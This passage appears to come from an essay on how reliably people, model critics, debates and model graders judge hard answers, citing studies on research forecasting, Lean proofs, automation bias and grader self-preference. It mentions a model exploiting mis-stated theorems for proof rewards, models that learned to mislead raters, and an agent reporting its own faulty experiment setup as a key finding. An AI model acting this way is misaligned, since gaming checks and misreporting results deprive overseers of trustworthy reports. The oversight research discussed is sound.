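In a cleaner test, people predict an experiment's measured result. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs in their own field, taking about nine minutes per pair. The majority answer was right for 48.9% of the pairs, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs and able to search earlier papers was right for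 64.4%.

The gap is seven pairs out of 45, so its size is very uncertain. Picking the most accurate specialist on each topic would have given 60.0%, though choosing them after the fact overstates the specialists' accuracy. The specialists matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which the paper compares to agreement among conference reviewers. But each specialist's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people tossing coins would match theirs 69% of the time. The specialists apparently had little shared knowledge to draw on, which explains why pooling their judgments didn't help.

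In neuroscience, more data supports the models' lead. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed 171 experts two versions of a recent paper's summary, one real and one with the findings changed. The experts picked the real one 63.4% of the time, and the most knowledgeable fifth for each item did so 66.2% of the time. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%. The researchers used a mechanical rule to determine each model's choice, taking whichever version the model gave the higher probability, word by word. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were probably using the description of the methods and not just detecting odd phrasing.

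In social science, GPT-4 and human forecasters are closer to a tie. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) reports a correlation of 0.85 for GPT-4 on a set of 70 survey experiments, at least as good as human forecasters.

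The main evidence in the experts' favor comes from *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a set of 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Many of the questions required a number or an explanation rather than a multiple-choice answer. Models were right on 14% to 26% of the questions and experts on about 20%. But the experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the results.

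An expert who is usually wrong but knows when to trust a prediction can be more useful than a model with slightly higher accuracy. But the useful predictions must be fairly rare. If experts averaged 20% by being right 80% of the time on one group of questions and 5% on all the others, the first group would hold only a fifth of the questions. The models Sehwag and colleagues highlight, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the newest. In Luo and colleagues' study, both models and experts were more often right when they were more confident, so poor calibration isn't a general feature of language models.

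Work from later in 2026 shows models improving at this but provides little evidence about people. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results can match or beat leading ones at picking the better of two ideas. It has not yet tested whether this helps anyone choose what to work on. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five recent models predict how 269 changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the results. Half the changes were meant to make the score worse, which may have made the direction easier to guess, and the study did not compare the models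 with people.

Experts and models also make different mistakes. Luo and colleagues found that item difficulty for people and for models correlated at only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. In the management study, either the trained models or the experts' majority was right on 77.5% of 89 items, well above what either achieved alone. Reaching that figure would require knowing which of the two was right on each item, but it suggests that the experts still have knowledge that the models lack.

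### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a rule can sometimes determine whether an answer is right even when no person can follow the answer. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every statement and step has an exact meaning. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

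Checking a formal proof by program is purely mechanical. The result doesn't depend on how confident the proof sounds, how long it is, or whether a person or a model wrote it. A proof covers every case its statement mentions, whereas a test suite tries a program on only a few inputs. The checking program could contain mistakes, but it is small enough for experts to examine closely, and the same program checks every theorem.

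A well-known example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and specialists have found and repaired errors in it. It relies on the odd-order theorem, which Walter Feit and John Thompson published in 1963. In 2012, a team led by Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of that theorem after about six years of work.

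In this case, mathematicians' overall judgment was better than their checking. They had accepted the odd-order theorem for decades, and it is true, but they had also accepted some wrong steps in the larger proof, which is hardly surprising in 15,000 pages. Specialists had studied this famous case for decades, so it alone doesn't show that a new proof of similar length would hold up as well after a few weeks of review.

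A checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement is the one people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone writing it in Lean forgets to require positive numbers, the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. People would discover that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. It is more dangerous to accidentally add a condition that no numbers can meet, such as x being both even and odd, because the statement then becomes trivially true. A checker would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might believe that a model had found a very short proof of Fermat's theorem.

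A model that earns rewards for checked proofs could learn to exploit such slips if it also writes the statements. Developers can prevent this by having people write or approve the statement and not letting the model change it. Raters then need to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, not the whole proof. For Fermat's theorem, that is a single line. For the classification, it includes an exact definition of every group on the list, which requires a specialist but is still far shorter than the 15,000-page proof.

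The checker also can't assess whether a result matters. It would accept endless true statements such as 1,234 + 5,678 = 6,912, and it gives no extra credit for a proof that explains why something is true. Importance and explanatory value remain holistic judgments. Most chatbot answers also have no formal statement to prove. A program could search the warfarin answers for the word "bleeding", but we would learn very little about their safety.

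### Carrying a test from easy cases to hard ones

Without a proof, a developer usually tests a rule or grader on questions with known answers and then uses it on the rest. Suppose pharmacists can check 800 of 1,000 answers, and a grader is right on 95% of those. If h is its accuracy on the other 200, its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × h

which could be anything from 76% to 96%. The test doesn't narrow this range unless the grader works about as well on hard answers as on easy ones, and that assumption is exactly what the developer can't check.

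Earlier researchers built a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behavior. It spotted flawed programs almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.993) when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them. In the study of misled raters, Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own models, which had come to give misleading answers without being deliberately trained to, and it did little better than guessing. A developer who had tested the detector only on planted errors would have had good reason to trust it.

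Accuracy can also fall gradually. The system for predicting research results was right on 77% of its full test set, 64.4% of the harder pairs that the specialists judged, and 63.6% in a test on 35 unpublished ideas. The last test is small, but it is the closest to how a developer would use the system. Accuracy can also differ between tasks that look alike. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's predictions shared 81% of their variance with the results on one machine learning task and 2% on another. A developer could therefore infer very little about a ninth task from the average over all eight in the study.

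Tests of human raters have the same problem. Planting errors in some answers shows whether raters catch errors of that kind. But a model trained on the raters' choices will keep making the errors they miss, so the planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones the model still makes.

A developer can reduce the risk by testing on questions that are hard for the rater but not for everybody. Wen and colleagues did this with the reading task, for which other people with no time limit had established the right answers. A method that keeps hurried readers from accepting wrong answers might also help specialists with questions that nobody can answer yet. This is an extrapolation, but the developer can at least sort the questions by difficulty and see whether accuracy falls as they get harder.

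Another option is to choose some of the hard answers at random and pay several experts to check them thoroughly, with as much time as they need. Random choice matters because the hard answers that someone has already checked are probably the easier ones. Even if experts check 50 randomly chosen hard answers and find that the grader was right about all of them, its true error rate on hard answers could still be nearly 6%.

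No expert can judge certain answers, however much time they have. The developer can wait for the outcome of a prediction, as the studies of research ideas did, or ask for a formal proof of a mathematical argument. Neither check is available for advice about a patient whose combination of illnesses no doctor has seen before, and a model's high score on ordinary medical questions is weak evidence that the advice is safe.

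## Does help from a model make human judgment better?

A rater who can't judge an answer unaided may be able to with a model's help. One model can point out flaws and leave the decision to the rater, or two models can argue for different answers before the rater decides. A developer can also let a model grade alone. Help usually makes people more accurate, but a person with a model often does worse than the model alone.

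### Critiques

Critiques from a second model, called a critic, are useful when confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Suppose a rater without medical training is leaning towards answer A, the warm one that allows ibuprofen. The critic adds a note that answer A leaves out the risk of bleeding when ibuprofen is taken with warfarin. The rater might never have thought of this, but can look it up in a minute.

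In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, and the critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to be misleading. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built CriticGPT, which reviews code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and describe them, so that they had known errors for training and testing. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

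CriticGPT caught more bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who used it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out false reports.

False alarms can cancel the benefit. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a serious error. A rater alone catches 8 of these and wrongly rejects 4 sound answers. A critic flags 16 of the 20 errors, but also objects to 16 sound answers:

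| What the rater does | Errors missed | Sound answers rejected | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 12 | 4 | 84 |
| Believes every critique | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| Checks every critique and sees through 12 false ones | 4 | 4 | 92 |

The same critic model improves or worsens a rater's judgment, depending on whether the rater can tell real flaws from invented ones. Raters find this hardest with the answers they most need help judging.

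Model critics have improved a lot since CriticGPT. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews of 124 research papers by Claude Opus 4.8 with reviews by well-paid experts. The human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the paper authors who answered a survey rated the ones they received as high or very high quality. Even so, both GPT-5.5 and former journal editors who didn't know which reviews were human rated the model's reviews higher on every criterion. The model's reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

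Earlier comparisons gave less clear results. As King and Worthington recount, human reviews of 119 articles in the journal BMJ Open raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, while two editors at a cardiology journal preferred models' reviews on five of seven criteria. King and Worthington didn't measure whether papers improved after authors read the reviews. A rater's task is different because they have to reach a verdict, and a list of twenty sound objections doesn't establish whether the work is good overall.

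### Debate

In a debate, two models defend different answers and a person who knows less than they do picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. Most experiments use questions about a long story that only the debaters can read. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, usually over several rounds.

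In an early study from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that a single exchange of arguments did not help people answer hard questions of this kind. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues tested longer debates between people. Judges were right 84% of the time after these debates, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate instead, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The accuracy of model judges rose from 48% to 76%. More persuasive debaters also led judges to the truth more often, which is encouraging because models keep getting more persuasive.

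Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested debate on more kinds of task, with weaker models as the judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task when the adviser had to defend an answer picked at random. It beat giving the judge no help when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed. A checked quotation supplies a missing fact, but it does little to help a judge who can't follow a hard proof.

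Debate may also help people who start with strong opinions. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about it. Their judgments were about 10% more accurate overall with debate than with a single adviser. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream views and 5% for skeptics, so debate did not close the gap between the two groups.

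All these experiments included a right answer and someone to defend it, which isn't guaranteed in practice. If both debaters wrongly believe that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, they may argue about the dose and never tell the judge that the combination raises the risk of bleeding.

### Is a person with a model better than either alone?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on this question in 2024. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Two of the experiments show how this can go either way:

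| Task | People | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

This pattern held more widely. When people were better than the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. The experiments used older systems, and few involved rating a chatbot's answers. As models improve, though, adding a person will probably make results worse on more tasks.

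The arithmetic shows how good a person has to be at choosing whom to believe. Suppose a rater is right on 70 of 100 pairs and a model on 80. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the model is right 20 times and the rater 10 times. If the rater sees the model's verdicts and picks the right side in a share s of the disagreements, the number of right verdicts is

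60 + 30 × s

Always siding with the model gives s = 2/3 and 80 right verdicts. Choosing between the rater and the model by coin toss gives 75, which is better than the rater alone but worse than the model. The combination beats the model only if s is above 2/3. Even perfect choices would give only 90 right verdicts, because the rater and the model were both wrong about the remaining 10 pairs.

In a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, 180 radiologists read chest x-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same x-ray. The researchers concluded that unless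 radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to both.

In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases. Physicians who could use it scored 76%, and those with only their usual references scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may not have known how to use the model well, so better training might have raised their scores.

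The best evidence on judging models' answers comes from a 2025 study of fact-checking by Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Combining human and model verdicts according to the model's confidence was more accurate than using either alone, and giving the people a model as an assistant helped further. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but showing them only the search results and evidence it had found made them better at deciding when to trust it.

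### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
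|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were good, radiologists with different levels of experience looked almost equally skilled. The more experienced ones did noticeably better only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the most experienced were misled more than half the time. A developer who tests raters only with a critic that is usually right could easily miss a similar weakness in them.

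Training in AI doesn't fully protect people from a model's errors either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians trained in AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those who received advice with planted errors in half the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received advice with no planted errors.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched a formula make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it do better than a person. In later experiments, people were much more willing to use an imperfect formula if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An employer could therefore get people to accept a formula by allowing small adjustments, which would limit how much they could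 worsen its forecasts.

The same rater can rely on a model's advice too much in some cases and too little in others. They may trust a model critic about drug doses, where it sounds precise, and ignore it about tone, where they feel sure of their own taste. Total accuracy doesn't distinguish these two faults, so a developer needs to count separately how often the rater accepts wrong advice and how often they reject good advice.

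Studies of people free to override a formula mostly support Meehl. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for job applicants. The test raised the average time new employees stayed. But managers who often overrode its recommendations hired employees who left sooner, so their exceptions seem to have been mostly mistakes.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) compared bail judges' overrides of an algorithm with what the algorithm would have achieved. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and were more likely to use relevant information it lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. This comes close to what Grove and Meehl had called for, which was to separate real exceptions to a rule ("broken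 legs") from imagined ones. It suggests that a developer should track each rater's overrides and let only raters with a good record overrule the rule.

People can also catch a formula's errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied workers who screened calls about child abuse with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. They had other information about the families, so they could spot errors in the score. A rater who sees only the answer and the critic's note has less information for spotting the critic's mistakes.

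### How well do models grade alone?

RAND, a policy research organization, directly compared model graders with people. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) treated experts' scores as the truth and measured how far other graders were from them. On two of the tasks, three people without special expertise used the same rubric as the models. The table gives the average error as a share of the scale:

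| Grader | School essays | Biology answers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4.1, whole rubric at once | 13.4% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4.1, criteria scored separately | 13.6% | 14.4% |

The model did at least as well as the non-experts and cost less than a thousandth as much. The essay figures cover different numbers of essays, but the model had a clear lead of 3 percentage points in a direct comparison. Its lead on the biology answers shrank from 5.3 points to 1.5, which was not statistically significant, when the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. With only three non-experts per task, one weak grader can change the results considerably.

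Giving the model a more elaborate procedure rarely helped. In judging whether chatbots had gone along with harmful requests, GPT-4.1 had an error of 9.8% when it applied the whole rubric at once and 23.5% when it scored each criterion separately. Smaller models sometimes benefited from a checklist. On the biology answers, checking one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. All these models are old now, so the methods may rank differently for current ones.

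Newer graders can still do worse than a simple rule. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on sets of human-rated texts. On one set of chatbot answers, the three models gave exactly the human score 39% to 55% of the time. A rule that gave fixed scores without reading the answers did so 60% of the time.

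On all seven sets with graded scales, the model graders also agreed more with each other than with people. For essays by language learners, average agreement was 0.38 between graders and 0.18 with the human scores, on a kappa scale that penalizes larger disagreements more. The people may have followed conventions that the rubric didn't state, such as being lenient with learners. If so, the models may not have misjudged the essays, though they still predicted the human scores poorly.

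Giving consistent scores does not make a grader more trustworthy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each. The models gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34. Nine people agreed almost perfectly with one another, perhaps because the answers came from a tiny, outdated model and many were plainly bad. Both graders were too generous, by 23 and 10 points out of 100.

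Graders without a reference answer can mistake copying for accuracy. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models on simple word-matching versions of the criteria that such graders use, and the models learned to copy passages from the documents they had been given. Their accuracy on medical questions with known answers fell from 51% to 21%, counting only answers the models stated themselves. A grader of this kind would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful to its source.

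### Do graders favor their own work?

A model grader often prefers its own answers, but this isn't always bias, since strong models may write better answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) observes that on open-ended questions it is hard to tell whether the grader is biased or its answers are better. Tasks with known answers avoid this problem.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used programs that either pass or fail a set of tests. A grader read each program and decided whether it would pass each test. The researchers looked only at tests that the program had really failed, and calculated

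self-preference ratio = share of its own failures the grader passes / share of unrelated models' failures it passes

If a grader wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 2% of other models' failures, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the grader doesn't favor its own answers.

| Grader | Verdicts that were right | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
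| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5, the most accurate grader, had by far the highest ratio. This is probably in part because it seldom missed other models' failures, so even a modest number of missed failures of its own makes the ratio large. A grader can miss its own errors without recognizing or favoring its own work. A model that misinterprets a problem will write a program based on that misinterpretation and then miss the bug when grading it. Either way, the developer has a grader that is least able to catch its own errors.

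On a second test, which used simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratios were much closer to 1 and only two of the 12 graders clearly favored themselves. Self-preference was stronger when graders chose between two answers than when they used a rubric. On HealthBench, which has no known answers, Pombal and colleagues compared graders with the majority vote of five models. Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than other models' answers, so a developer can't correct every grader by the same amount.

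Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

Model graders may also favor model-written text in general. Meta AI removed sections such as the introduction from published computer science papers and had models write replacements of about the same length. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), model graders preferred the replacements to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the graders used a model-written rubric, they preferred the replacements every time. Meta's researchers said the rubric rewarded breadth and fluency and penalized deliberate omissions.

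That is a mistake only if the originals were better, and there is little evidence that they were. Meta revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher, which makes the graders favor experts but doesn't test whether the experts' sections are better. It then trained a writing model against the new rubrics and collected 38 human judgments, but these compared the trained model with its untrained version, not with experts. Still, published authors presumably knew what their own papers needed, so it would be risky to train a writer using a grader that rejects their work four times out of five.

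The research group Epoch AI has a clearer standard, because it gave models the kind of work its own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch's staff recognized that the setup was faulty, but a grader that had made the same error would probably have accepted the finding.

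### What would show that a grader is better than people?

Developers usually test a model grader by checking how often it agrees with human raters. This test can show that the grader resembles people but not that it is better than them, because each human mistake it corrects lowers its score.

Suppose raters choose the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs. A perfect grader would agree with them on those 70 and disagree on the other 30. Another grader might be right on only 40 pairs, repeating all 30 of the raters' mistakes and adding 30 of its own. It would also agree with them on 70 pairs, and it could even look more human than the perfect grader because it shares their mistakes. A grader that agrees with these raters 70% of the time could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% accurate.

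A model that agrees with people more than they agree with each other isn't necessarily a better judge. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three people compared answers with a reference answer. The people's average kappa was 0.80. Four models, with kappas of 0.80 to 0.81, exceeded the human level by enough for the researchers to call them "super-consistent". Han and colleagues note that such a model may be more reliable than people or may be oversimplifying a complicated judgment.

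The most careful test based on agreement is the one Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have rated the same answers:

1. Set Ana's ratings aside and treat Ben's and Carla's as the standard.
2. Compare how closely Ana and the model each match that standard.
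3. Repeat this with Ben set aside, and then with Carla.
4. Accept the model if it does well enough against at least half of the people, with some allowance for its lower cost.

In nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. This is good evidence that a model can stand in for an additional rater from the same group. But models are still judged by how well they agree with that group, so if Ben and Carla both prefer the warmer answer about warfarin, a model that also prefers it will score higher than one that noticed the bleeding risk.

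To show that a grader is better, a developer needs evidence from outside the group, though less of it than one might expect. Where the grader and the raters agree, they are right equally often, so only the disagreements need checking. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 100 pairs, and specialists with plenty of time, who don't know which verdict came from the model, side with the grader on 21. By the same formula as for experts who depart from a rule, the grader's accuracy is higher by

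0.30 × (2 × 0.70 − 1) = 12 percentage points

If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so 30 disagreements are barely enough to show a difference. The comparison doesn't measure accuracy on the 70 pairs where the two agreed, and both could be wrong about many of those.

The specialists also need a better basis for their verdicts than the raters had. They can run further tests on code, and a pharmacist can look up the interaction to check the warfarin answers. If the specialists only reread the two answers and pick the one they like, the developer has another opinion but still doesn't know who was right.
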